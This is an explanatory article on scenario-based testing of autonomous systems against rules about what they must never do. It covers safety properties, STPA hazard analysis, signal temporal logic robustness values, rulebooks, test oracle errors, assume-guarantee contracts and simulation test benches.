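# Scenario-based testing of autonomous AI systems against rules about what they must not do

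## Background: autonomous systems and rules about what they must not do

Scenario-based testing checks how a machine or program behaves by putting it, usually in simulation, into situations that engineers have described in advance. The method developed through work on self-driving cars, and researchers now also apply it to robots and other machines. The tests check rules about what a system must do and rules about what it must never do. The second kind is harder to test, for reasons that computer scientists worked out in the 1970s and 1980s.

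### Basic terms

An *autonomous system* is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task, with little or no human direction as it acts. Examples include a parcel drone that chooses its own route around a storm and a program that reads a company's post and pays its invoices. A drone that a pilot steers by radio is not autonomous. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) count road vehicles, medical and delivery robots, aircraft and underwater vehicles among the safety-critical autonomous systems. They point out that these systems have no qualified person at hand to deal with an unusual situation, so somebody has to argue beforehand that the system will deal with it safely alone.

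Engineers write down what they want from a system as requirements. A *positive requirement* states what the system must do, such as "the drone shall set the parcel down within a metre of the target." A *negative requirement* states what it must not do under any conditions, such as "the drone shall never fly over a school playground." *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026) applies the term "negative requirement" to naval undersea vehicles. For example, a hypothetical survey vehicle that maps the seabed for days, out of reach of its operators, has the negative requirement that it must never come within 500 m of a marked cable.

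*Verification* means checking whether a system meets its written requirements, and *validation* means checking whether a system that meets them does what people needed. Suppose a robot mower must stop its blades within half a second of touching an obstacle. An engineer can verify this with a stopwatch, but the mower may still fail validation because the blades could injure a hedgehog in that half second.

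A system's *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. For example, BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, describes a "motorway chauffeur" that drives a car by itself on motorways and motorway-like roads, so a town street is outside its ODD.

A *scenario* describes a situation and how it unfolds, including the surroundings, the other actors and the system's task. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2020) explains that a scenario becomes a test case when criteria for passing and failing are added. Engineers write scenarios at several levels of detail, usually three, which *SCEML* (Schütt, Braun et al., 2021) illustrates with a car and a bicycle at a junction. The *functional scenario* describes in plain language how the car turns right while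 the bicycle crosses the street. The *logical scenario* gives ranges: a lane 2.5 to 3.5 m wide, a car moving at 1.0 to 2.0 m/s and a bicycle at 0.8 to 1.2 m/s. The *concrete scenario* fixes every value (3.0 m, 1.3 m/s and 1.0 m/s), and a simulator can run only scenarios at this level. Varying the three values in steps of 0.1 yields 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios, even with the weather, the light and the cyclist's clothing unchanged.

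*Digital engineering* means designing and testing a system using linked models, simulators, software versions and test records. These links let an engineer who changes a drone's route planner rerun last month's scenarios on the new version and compare the results.

### Why "never" is hard to test

Suppose the drone must land within a metre of its target in at least 95 of 100 trials, in winds up to a stated speed. A team flies the 100 trials and counts the landings within a metre. The count may be close to 95, but the requirement sets how much testing is enough.

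A rule that an autonomous system must never do something covers every run the system will ever make, in every situation it will meet. If the rule is never to fly over a certain playground, a single flight over it shows that the system has broken the rule, but a thousand flights that avoid it don't prove that the next one will. Compliance is hard to confirm more because the rule covers every case than because it is a prohibition. A rule that a car must stop at every red light is worded positively, but compliance is just as hard to confirm because the rule forbids the car to pass any red light.

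*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the terms still used for two kinds of requirement on programs in which several processes run at once. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. In the paper's main example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first process never adds a message to a full buffer and the second never takes one from an empty buffer. Safety properties need not involve injury. For example, a rule that an office program must never pay the same invoice twice is also a safety property.

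Eight years later Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea exact. They treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property P as the set of executions that satisfy it. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ. Then P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P,

there is some i such that, for every continuation β, the sequence σᵢβ is also outside P.

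If an execution breaks the rule, it has done so by some identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. A tester can therefore stop the run at that point, because a single finite recording is enough to show that the system broke the rule.

A liveness property, by contrast, can still be satisfied no matter how an execution has begun, so waiting can never refute "the parcel will eventually arrive". Engineers avoid this problem by setting deadlines. If the parcel must arrive within two hours, missing the deadline is a violation that nothing later can undo, so the requirement is formally a safety property.

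Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In practice, a drone that never takes off breaks no negative requirement, so a record without violations means little unless the system was doing its job at the time.

Clean test runs cannot prove that a system will never break a rule. As the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra put it, testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. He illustrated this in his undated lecture *On the reliability of programs*. His university's computer multiplied 27-bit numbers, which gives 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At 2¹⁴ multiplications per second, trying them all would take about 30,000 years. He argued that testing a sample would not be enough either, because it could miss whole classes of critical cases.

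Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, finds an exception in Dijkstra's own writing: testing can prove a function correct if it accepts only finitely many inputs and every one is tried. The multiplier meets this condition, but trying all its inputs would take 30,000 years, so the exception can be of little practical use.

Dijkstra objected to treating a mechanism as a black box, judging it only by its inputs and outputs. Somebody who looks inside can reason that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs and held that only a convincing proof could raise confidence significantly. Lamport gave such a proof for the buffer. He attached a statement to each point in the program, showed that the statements hold at the start, and showed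 that no step of either process can make one of them false. The buffer therefore never overflows, in any of the enormous number of orders in which the two processes might take turns.

### What learned behaviour changes

A proof of that kind needs an exact statement of correct behaviour and a program whose code supports reasoning about untested cases. Systems that learn from data lack both. Engineers train a camera system on examples because no one can completely describe what a cyclist looks like. Hodge and colleagues note that older standards such as ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a road vehicle's electronics, assume deterministic software and boundary conditions that engineers have set in advance. The environment of an autonomous system, however, may be only partly specified at design time, or even unknown.

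It is also harder to generalize from tested cases to untested ones. Scenario-based testing often assumes what Neurohr and colleagues call smoothness, meaning that a slight change in a parameter produces a slight change in the outcome. Under this assumption, a car that brakes in time for a bicycle moving at 1.0 m/s and for one at 1.1 m/s should also brake in time for one at 1.05 m/s. This is reasonable for the physics of braking, but it can't simply be assumed for learned perception, which can misclassify an object after a minor change in the image. Hazards can also depend on combinations of conditions. Hodge and colleagues describe an obstacle that causes trouble only when other obstacles are in particular places. They add that the usual measures of a learned component hide such local failures because they average its performance over a fixed set of data. These measures are therefore a poor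 guide to whether a system will ever do something it must not do.

Unlike Dijkstra's multiplications, the situations a car can meet on a street cannot be counted, and they keep changing. Neurohr and colleagues mention new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules, and human drivers who change their habits because automated cars have appeared. A set of scenarios that was complete when engineers wrote it may be incomplete by the time the car is on sale. The system can change too. If its makers retrain it or it adapts in use, earlier test runs without a violation are evidence about the previous version.

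These problems are not entirely new. In 1972 Dijkstra complained about interrupts that arrived at "unpredictable and irreproducible moments", and Lamport's processes could take their turns in any order. But both men could list the program's possible steps and reason about all of them. Engineers cannot do this for a system with a large learned component in an open environment, so they have to rely more on testing, which Dijkstra thought was inadequate for the purpose.

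### From counting miles to choosing scenarios

The car industry traditionally tested vehicles statistically, by driving long distances on real roads and counting the failures. Schütt and colleagues accept that this distance-based testing gives the most reliable results, but they reject it as impractical because a convincing comparison with human drivers would take billions of kilometres, which would have to be driven again after any change to the software. The problem became pressing at Level 3 of the vehicle automation scale set by the engineering association SAE. From that level on, BASt explains, drivers may turn to other activities and need not monitor the system, though they must take over when it prompts them.

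Most of those kilometres would also be uneventful. *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* (2024) argues for simulation on the ground that testers can go straight to the critical situations and skip the long stretches between them.

The German PEGASUS project turned this idea into a procedure. It ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with funding from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) coordinated the work. According to its project page, *PEGASUS*, the 17 participants included the carmakers Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, and the inspection company TÜV SÜD. They wanted to know what an automated vehicle should be able to do and how to prove that it does so reliably. Existing tests and approvals were either too slow and costly or incomplete, and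 each manufacturer had its own. The project used the motorway chauffeur as its worked example.

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes the method's first steps. Engineers derive logical scenarios from recorded traffic and from general knowledge of how people will use the function. They use the scenarios to work out what the vehicle must do and how to judge it, then store scenarios and criteria together in a database with a uniform format. Neurohr and colleagues describe the remaining steps in a framework drawn mainly from PEGASUS and a second project, ENABLE-S3. Engineers derive test cases, run them in simulation or on a track, evaluate the runs, and use the results to argue that the vehicle is safe. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) credit PEGASUS with introducing scenarios to the field. ENABLE-S3 probably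 deserves some of that credit, but much of the later work builds on the PEGASUS method.

A car on public roads meets situations about as often as real traffic produces them, whereas a scenario catalogue contains only what its compilers put in. Schütt and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike a formal proof, scenario-based testing cannot claim to cover every possible input. According to Neurohr and colleagues, both ways of filling a catalogue leave gaps, because experts cannot list everything that might happen in an open world and recorded data can reveal only what left a trace in the recordings.

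### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, accounts for this gap. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which means safety from harm that arises when no part has failed but the system as designed cannot cope with the situation. Hodge and colleagues describe the standard as sorting scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether the system is safe in them. The invented examples below use the car turning right across a bicycle's path.

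| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A cyclist in daylight; the car has passed this test many times | Area 2: a cyclist against a low sun; engineers know that the camera struggles |
| **Unknown** | A cyclist in carnival costume; nobody has tried it, and the car would stop | Area 3: a cyclist carrying a large mirror; nobody has thought of it, and the car would not stop |

In verification, engineers concentrate on area 2 and look for the boundary between where the system fails and where it is safe. In validation, they concentrate on area 3 and search for *triggering conditions*, the combinations of circumstances that expose a shortcoming in the system, such as the mirror reflecting the road at a particular angle. The standard calls for evidence that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level, but not for area 3 to be empty.

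For a negative requirement, a test that finds a violation moves a scenario from area 3 (unknown and unsafe) to area 2 (known and unsafe), and a successful repair makes it known and safe. A test that finds no violation in a new scenario also adds to what engineers know, but it doesn't shrink area 3, because that scenario was already safe. Engineers can't determine the size of area 3 from test records, because it contains only scenarios nobody has tried. New scenarios also enter area 3 as the world changes, which is why Neurohr and colleagues regard monitoring throughout a vehicle's life as inevitable.

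## Turning a negative requirement into a pass or fail check

Engineers need to define what counts as a violation before they can judge a scenario safe or unsafe. The rule "Keep away from the cable" doesn't say how close is too close, so two engineers watching the same recording could disagree about whether the vehicle obeyed. To turn such a rule into a check that a computer can run, engineers identify the harm it should prevent, write the rule as a sentence, choose what to measure, and then write a formula.

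### From a hazard to a written rule

Fasano and Silva derive negative requirements from hazard analysis, mission analysis, legal review and ethical assessment. Their examples include bans on entering restricted areas, limits on what a vehicle may do near sensitive infrastructure, and a duty to abort the mission when sensors degrade. They want each "shall not" to trace to a specific hazard or legal constraint, so that whoever accepts the remaining risk can see why the rule exists.

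*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which originated at MIT, is a common form of hazard analysis. Older methods such as fault tree analysis concentrate on components that fail, whereas STPA looks for unsafe interactions between components, even when every component works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* divides the work into four steps. Analysts first list the losses to prevent and the *hazards* behind them. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. Second, they diagram which controllers command which processes and what feedback the controllers receive. Third, they ask when each command would be unsafe. Fourth, they look for reasons why the system might issue it anyway.

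In the first step, analysts turn each hazard into a rule by inverting it. In the handbook's aviation example, the hazard "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes the constraint that aircraft must satisfy those standards. For the survey vehicle, the loss is a damaged cable, the hazard is a vehicle within 500 m of the cable, and the constraint is that the vehicle must never be within that distance. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list a similar hazard, "aircraft enters prohibited area". The handbook warns against hazards such as "aircraft experiences unsafe flight", which leave "unsafe" undefined. It also recommends constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. For instance, if the vehicle does get within 500 m of the cable, it must detect this and leave. A run that breaks the first rule can still pass or fail the second.

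The third step yields narrower rules about single commands. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) lists six ways a command can be hazardous: the controller sends it, fails to send it, sends it too early or too late, stops it too soon or applies it too long. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) supplies sentence templates such as "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E". In a train door example from *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016), the controller must not send the close command while the train is stopped and aligned with the platform, the door is open and a person is in the doorway. Software can generate such sentences once an analyst has marked the dangerous combinations.

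In a report for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Harkleroad (2013) found that STPA, like any other method, cannot ensure that analysts capture all safety issues, because the result depends on their information, expertise and resources. He also found that analysts still derived detailed requirements from the fourth step's scenarios ad hoc. Automatic generation helps with the third step but adds to the number of rules, which is already a problem. According to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), an analysis of a complex system such as a helicopter operation can produce up to a few thousand requirements, and engineers lack frameworks for ranking them.

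### The advice against "shall not"

Many requirements engineers would reject the sentence "the vehicle shall never come within 500 m of the cable" because it is worded negatively. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) advises against using the word "not" because it implies "not ever", which nobody can verify in a finite time, and because a system has a very large number of things it should not do. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist in its Systems Engineering Handbook, also asks for requirements to be stated positively.

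In INCOSE's examples, "The system shall not fail" becomes a requirement for at least 95% availability. "The system shall not contain mercury" becomes an exposure limit of 0.025 mg per cubic metre over eight hours, since no instrument can confirm that the amount is exactly zero. Both rewrites replace an absolute rule with a tolerance, which is sensible where some failures or some mercury are acceptable. Rewriting the cable rule the same way ("on at least 95% of missions") would allow a breach on one mission in twenty. Engineers could instead write that the vehicle "shall remain at least 500 m from the cable". This wording satisfies NASA's checklist but, like the rule about red lights, is no easier to confirm than a prohibition.

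Fasano and Silva want prohibitions stated explicitly. Safety analyses and policies often imply them, they argue, but military programmes rarely manage them as formal requirements, each linked to a hazard and to a test that is repeated after every retraining. Positive requirements can't replace prohibitions, because a learned planner may complete its survey in a way that nobody thought to rule out.

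The two positions are closer than they look. INCOSE accepts "not" when engineers can verify it unambiguously, as in "shall not be red" once they specify which shades count as red. Fasano and Silva also want prohibitions that engineers can test. It makes sense to keep the prohibition and make it precise enough that testers can pass or fail any single run.

### Quantity, threshold, time and conditions

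"Distance from the cable" can mean several things. A vehicle that is 400 m to one side of the cable and 300 m above it is 500 m away in a straight line, so it complies if engineers measure that distance and breaks the rule if they measure horizontally. They must also choose whether to measure from the middle of the vehicle or the nearest part of its hull, and whether to measure to the cable's charted line or its true position on the seabed. For the survey vehicle, they choose the horizontal distance from the hull to the charted line.

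Some thresholds come from an authority and others from a calculation. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for a robot vehicle in a warehouse. The vehicle's minimum distance from people and other moving objects is the distance it needs to stop in the worst case, when both are heading towards each other at full speed. Suppose the vehicle moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s². It travels 2 m in the two seconds it takes to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 3 m in that time, so the threshold must be at least 5 m, plus an allowance for the delay before braking starts.

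The warehouse rule for stationary objects applies "at all times", but a test has a beginning and an end, so the rule needs a time window. It also needs to state the conditions under which it applies, and INCOSE calls for these to be in separate clauses. With both added, the cable rule reads: "From launch until recovery, while the vehicle is steering itself, the horizontal distance between its hull and the charted line of the cable shall be at least 500 m."

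### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

*Temporal logic* is a notation for statements about how things unfold over time. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) lists the usual operators of linear temporal logic: "always", "eventually", "until" and "next". Computer scientists introduced this logic for programs, which move from one step to the next. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) adds clock time and measured quantities, so it suits vehicles. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, use two of its operators for a benchmark of self-driving software. G ("globally") requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval, and F ("eventually") requires it to hold at one moment at least. With d(t) for the distance at time t, and T for the time of recovery, the cable rule becomes

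G₍₀,T₎ (d(t) ≥ 500), for all t from launch (0) to recovery (T), both included.

"Never closer than 500 m" and "always at least 500 m away" both translate into this formula, so the dispute about the word "not" makes no difference here.

Nolan, Fifarek and Hoffman (2016), in *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems in a Model Based Engineering Context*, estimate that mastering temporal logic takes years. They let engineers choose from a set of sentence patterns with a formal meaning, such as "absence" (something never happens) and "response" (one event must follow another).

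STL also assigns each run a *robustness value*, which is positive if the run kept the rule and negative if it broke it. For the cable rule, the value is the smallest margin during the run:

ρ = min (d(t) − 500), over all t from 0 to T.

Suppose a run produces distances of 820, 610, 515 and 590 m. The margins are 320, 110, 15 and 90 m, so the robustness value is +15, the smallest margin. If the third distance were 480 m, the value would be −20. At exactly 500 m the value would be 0, which complies with "at least 500 m" but breaks "more than 500 m", so engineers must use the requirement's wording to decide whether the run passes.

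Other operators work similarly. "Eventually" takes the largest value over the interval, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. Formulas that combine different units are a problem because 15 m and 2 hours can't be compared. Engineers can rescale the quantities or report each rule separately.

A pass result alone would not distinguish a margin of 15 m from one of 320 m. Testers can search for violations by looking for scenarios that make the margin as small as possible. Designers can also use the margin. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a planner that must keep it above a set minimum while calculating its steering.

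The smallest margin is only one way to score a run. Chang and colleagues formalise 19 driving rules and give each a violation score. Its sign is the opposite of the robustness value's, so a vehicle that came within 480 m would score +20. For the distance to other vehicles, they use the worst moment by default but also try the sum of all shortfalls. Suppose one run dips to 480 m for a single reading and another stays at 495 m for ten readings. The first run is worse if scored by its worst moment (20 against 5), but the second is worse if scored by the sum (50 against 20). Someone worried about a single close pass would therefore use the worst moment, while someone worried about prolonged exposure would use the sum.

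Some rules do not fit this scheme because they concern what could happen. One example is "The vehicle must never enter a place from which it has no way back to the surface." A recording shows only the path the vehicle took, so it can't show whether another path existed. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* describes a different logic, computation tree logic, which can express "along at least one path". To check such a rule, engineers need a model of the possible paths as well as the recording.

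### Passes that test nothing

A survey vehicle that stays at least 9 km from the cable for a whole run has a robustness value of +8,500. It passes by a far wider margin than the vehicle that came within 515 m, but its run shows almost nothing about how it behaves near a cable. A high average robustness over many runs may only mean that the vehicle stayed far from the cable in most of them.

Rules with conditions have the same weakness. Petzold and von Hanxleden write rules like the train door one as G(c → ¬a), which means that whenever context c holds, the controller does not send command a. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a thousand runs with an empty doorway would all pass.

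Testers can guard against this by recording whether each run tested the rule. For the cable, they might count only runs in which the shortest route between two survey areas crosses the 500 m zone. Bartocci and colleagues automate this kind of check for traffic scenarios. Their tool turns a scenario's description into a monitor and keeps only the simulations that match the description. In an overtaking scenario, for example, one car must start 10 to 20 m behind another and finish ahead of it in the same lane. If it never overtakes, the tool discards the run.

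Such a filter can discard valid passes if it depends on how the system under test behaves. If the survey vehicle detects the cable from 2 km away and takes a detour, the run is a genuine pass, but a filter that requires a close approach would discard it. The filter should instead depend on the task and the surroundings, which the tester controls.

An idle vehicle, like the drone that never takes off, passes even in a well-chosen scenario. Testers can catch this by checking the same runs against a positive requirement with a deadline, such as F₍₀,₁₂ ₕ₎ (survey complete). STPA can supply this rule too, because the handbook lists a lost mission as a possible loss and an unfinished surveillance flight as a hazard. Petzold and von Hanxleden add "desired control actions" to the analysis, so their formulas also state what the controller must eventually do. Testers should then count the runs that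 satisfy both rules. If a vehicle keeps its distance in all of 1,000 runs but completes the survey in only 40, only those 40 show that it can do its job while keeping its distance.

### Rules that conflict

Sometimes no available action satisfies every rule. Chang and colleagues describe a real case in which a scooter rider fell from the bicycle lane into the path of a Waymo car. The car could not both avoid the rider and keep its lane, so it swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites crossing a line to avoid an obstacle as an example of choosing the "lesser evil".

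A *rulebook* deals with this by ranking the rules. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines a rule as a function r that gives each run x a number, r(x), which is zero or more and measures how badly the run broke the rule. The rulebook consists of the rules and their order of priority. Run x is at least as good as run y if,

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

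A run can do worse on one rule and still be the better run only if it does better on a more important rule. Suppose a car can either swerve, crossing the line by 0.4 m, or stay in its lane and hit the rider. Swerving is the better run because the collision rule ranks above the line rule. The order may also leave two rules unranked against each other, in which case, for some pairs of runs, neither is better.

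Chang and colleagues also condense the ranking into a single number. Each rule has a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules below it, and a run's *error value* is the sum of the weights of the rules it broke. In their example, four rules have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a run that breaks the first and one of the last two scores 9. A collision alone scores 8, more than the other three violations combined. The error value does not reflect how badly a run broke each rule.

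A ranking has to come from somebody's judgement. The same authors describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which put the passengers' comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Few people would write down that ranking in advance. Chang and colleagues compared their rules and ranking with a public dataset of human preferences between driving paths and found that they agreed well, which supports the ranking for ordinary driving.

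In a rulebook, a negative requirement also holds under all conditions only if no other rule outranks it. Suppose the survey vehicle can avoid a crewed submersible only by passing the cable at 480 m. If the collision rule ranks higher, the vehicle did the right thing, but its robustness value for the cable rule is still −20. To excuse the violation, a tester must show that no other available route would have satisfied both rules, which takes more than a recording of the run. INCOSE is stricter and treats requirements that the system can't satisfy together as a defect in the text. Rulebooks are more useful for unforeseen conflicts. When engineers can foresee a conflict, writing the exception into the rule's conditions is better because the check stays a simple pass or fail.

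### Rules that need judgement

The rule of *proportionality* in the law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. No sensor can measure whether harm is excessive. NASA's checklist warns against similar words, including "adequate", "appropriate", "sufficient" and "safe", because nobody can verify a requirement that depends on them.

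Engineers can replace the proportionality requirement with a measurable rule, such as a ban on releasing a weapon within 2 km of a hospital. This rule will sometimes forbid a lawful attack, and it will permit a disproportionate one 3 km away. Passing every test would be evidence that the system follows the 2 km rule, but only indirect evidence that its attacks are proportionate.

Testers can also check whether the vehicle followed the required procedure. Fasano and Silva include limits on engagement authority among their negative requirements, and testers can check the log for any action taken without a recorded human authorisation. A person still makes the judgement, and the test checks only that the vehicle did not act before receiving it. Fasano and Silva also propose encoding legal and ethical limits as executable logic for times when a vehicle is out of contact, which they regard as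 delegated human judgement. This is plausible for forbidden areas and types of target, but much less so for proportionality, because someone would have to weigh harm against advantage in advance, for situations they have not seen.

### Errors in the test oracle

A *test oracle* is the procedure that decides whether a run broke a rule. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a comparison between the system's behaviour and an independent standard, which can produce a pass-or-fail verdict or a degree of compliance. An oracle can fail a run that followed the rule or pass one that broke it. Engineers usually notice the first error because they investigate failures, but they seldom have a reason to re-examine a pass.

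The formula itself may be wrong. Petzold and von Hanxleden examined an earlier published translation of the rule that a controller must not send a command too late. With c for the context that calls for the command and a for the command, the formula was

G((c → a) ∧ ¬(c U a)), where U means "until".

They showed that the formula rejects runs in which the controller sends the command on time. In fact, it rejects every run in which the context arises. Whenever the context c holds, the first part of the formula requires the command a, but if c and a hold together, "c until a" is true and the second part fails. The oracle therefore passes only runs in which the context never arises, and those runs don't test the requirement. Their replacement requires the command at the first moment the context holds.

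A violation can also occur between readings and go unrecorded. Suppose the simulator records the survey vehicle's distance every two minutes and the vehicle can move at 2 m/s, or 240 m between readings. Between readings of 515 m and 590 m, it could have moved 82.5 m in, to 432.5 m, and then 157.5 m back out. The oracle would still report +15. Engineers can record more often, or subtract the furthest the vehicle could have strayed between readings from the reported value.

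An oracle also gives wrong results if it shares the vehicle's errors. If the navigation system is wrong by 60 m, the vehicle may log a distance of 540 m when the true distance is 480 m. An oracle that reads this log will pass a run that should fail, so it must measure distance independently of the vehicle. In simulation, it can use the true position.

Made-up recordings with known answers are an easy way to test an oracle. For the cable rule, they should include distances of 515, 500 and 480 m, and an empty file. In many programming languages, a check that all readings are at least 500 returns "true" if there are no readings, so a simulation that crashed at the start would count as a pass.

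### Contracts between components

The cable rule applies to the whole vehicle, but separate teams build its navigation, route planning and steering. An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component may assume about its inputs and surroundings and what it must then ensure. Nolan and colleagues attach such contracts to a model of the system's architecture using AGREE, a tool developed by the University of Minnesota and Rockwell Collins. Engineers can then check whether the components' guarantees together imply the system's rule, without analysing the whole system at once.

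For the survey vehicle, the contracts might look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Its sonar gets an echo from the seabed | The estimated position is within 40 m of the true one |
| Route planner | The chart shows the cable | The route stays at least 560 m from the charted line |
| Steering | The current is below a stated speed | The hull stays within 20 m of the route, going by the estimated position |

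In the worst case the vehicle is 560 − 20 − 40 = 500 m from the line, so the three guarantees together imply the rule as long as all three assumptions hold. Engineers can also write each guarantee in STL and test it separately.

Contracts also help explain a violation. Suppose a run reaches 480 m and the records show that the planner and the steering kept their guarantees but the estimated position was 60 m out. If the sonar had its echo, the navigation broke its contract. If the vehicle had crossed a trench too deep for an echo, the navigation met its contract, because a contract applies only while its assumption is true. The fault then lies in the design, which relied on an echo that was not always available. For this kind of reason, NASA's checklist includes stating and confirming every assumption. Engineers also need a rule for when an assumption fails, such as Fasano and Silva's duty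 to abort when sensors degrade. For the survey vehicle, the rule could be "If the sonar has had no echo for 60 seconds, the vehicle shall turn away from the cable."

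## What a digital engineering environment contains and how a test runs in it

A survey vehicle can make only a few runs at sea for an oracle to check, so engineers run most tests in a digital engineering environment. The parts of this environment are often poorly linked. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) describes scenarios, simulators and logs that sit in separate tools, with engineers moving information between them by hand. Practitioners interviewed for the paper estimated that automating this work could cut validation effort by 50 to 80%.

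### The parts and what passes between them

The environment contains requirement records, which hold each rule's wording, its hazard and its formula. It also contains an *architecture model*, which shows the system's components and what each sends to the others. In the survey vehicle, the navigation software sends an estimated position to the route planner, which sends a route to the steering. Engineers can use this model to work out which components could cause a violation and therefore have to be in the test.

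The simulator tracks the true state of the simulated world and moves it forward in small steps. A vehicle model calculates how the hull responds to its thrusters and the current. Sensor models turn the true state into the imperfect readings that real sensors would produce. The software under test receives only those readings, while the test oracle receives the true state. Engineers can also deliberately corrupt a reading, delay a message or switch off a component, which is called *fault injection*.

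AutonomyLens is a design for linking these parts. An engineer describes a scenario once, in a form that does not depend on any simulator, and a language model translates it into settings for a particular simulator. Each run produces a "scenario trace", which puts the vehicle's data and the state of its surroundings on one timeline. In the paper's example, a drone searching a forested canyon loses sight of a missing person. The trace shows that a gust of wind and poor satellite reception coincided with the loss, and the language model proposes new scenarios with stronger gusts or earlier signal loss. Agrawal and his co-authors want developers to review everything the language model produces, because it can invent explanations. Their paper presents an early architecture and reports no test results.

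### One test of the cable rule

Suppose the survey vehicle has to reach a strip of seabed beyond a bend in the cable. The shortest route passes 300 m from the charted line, so the planner must find a longer one. The concrete scenario starts the vehicle 6 km from the point where it should turn, heading straight for the cable. It also includes a fault: the sonar that measures speed over the seabed reads 1% low. The environment then repeats five steps many times per simulated second:

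1. The simulator passes the vehicle's true position and speed to the sensor models.
2. The sensor models produce readings, and the fault injector lowers the speed reading by 1%.
3. The navigation software estimates the vehicle's position from the readings.
4. The planner and the steering software choose a thruster command.
5. The vehicle model calculates the resulting movement, and the simulator updates the true position.

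After 6 km, the navigation software has counted only 5,940 m, so the vehicle is 60 m closer to the cable than the software estimates. The vehicle turns and passes the cable at a true distance of 480 m, which the software estimates as 540 m. The oracle uses the true distance and reports a robustness value of −20.

The environment stores this result with the scenario, the versions of the software and of every model, and the random seed, the number that sets the simulator's random choices. It also stores both positions over time. An engineer who compares them finds the 60 m gap and traces it to the speed reading. After the team adds a second way of determining the position, it can run the same scenario on the new software. If somebody changes the limit from 500 to 600 m, the team can also follow the links from the limit to every test it must repeat.

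Defence testers mostly still keep this information in documents. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), written for the Pentagon's operational test office, recommended digital links from a mission's requirements through to the final assessment. The team converted an existing test plan for a radar system into a model, which showed that the conversion is feasible but not that the model leads to better tests.

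### Test benches and their costs

The same scenario can run with more or less of the real vehicle present. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) defines a *test bench* as the hardware and software on which a test case runs. A *test bench configuration* is the exact set of elements and parameter values that a tester chooses for one test. A component is "in the loop" if it reacts to the simulator and its output changes what the simulator does next.

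| Test bench | What is real | What it can reveal | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The vehicle's software | Bad decisions, across very many scenarios | Cheap and fast, and needs no prototype; misses faults in the vehicle's computer |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and the vehicle's own computer, sometimes with sensors or thrusters | Late commands, overload, faulty connections | Needs a set of hardware for each bench; runs no faster than real time |
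| Mixed live and virtual | The whole vehicle in real air or water, with some objects simulated | Effects of real motion, weather and sensor noise | Needs a vehicle, a crew and a test range; does not test whether sensors detect the simulated objects |
| Digital twin | A stream of data from a vehicle in service, which updates the simulation | Effects of one vehicle's wear or of current conditions | Needs constant data and upkeep; only as good as its latest update |

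If a survey takes 12 hours and the software bench runs 100 times faster than real time, one computer can simulate a thousand surveys in five days. One hardware bench, which runs in real time, would take 500 days. But the hardware bench can show that the vehicle's own computer takes three seconds to plan a detour that a desktop computer plans almost at once, and a vehicle moving at 2 m/s covers 6 m in that time.

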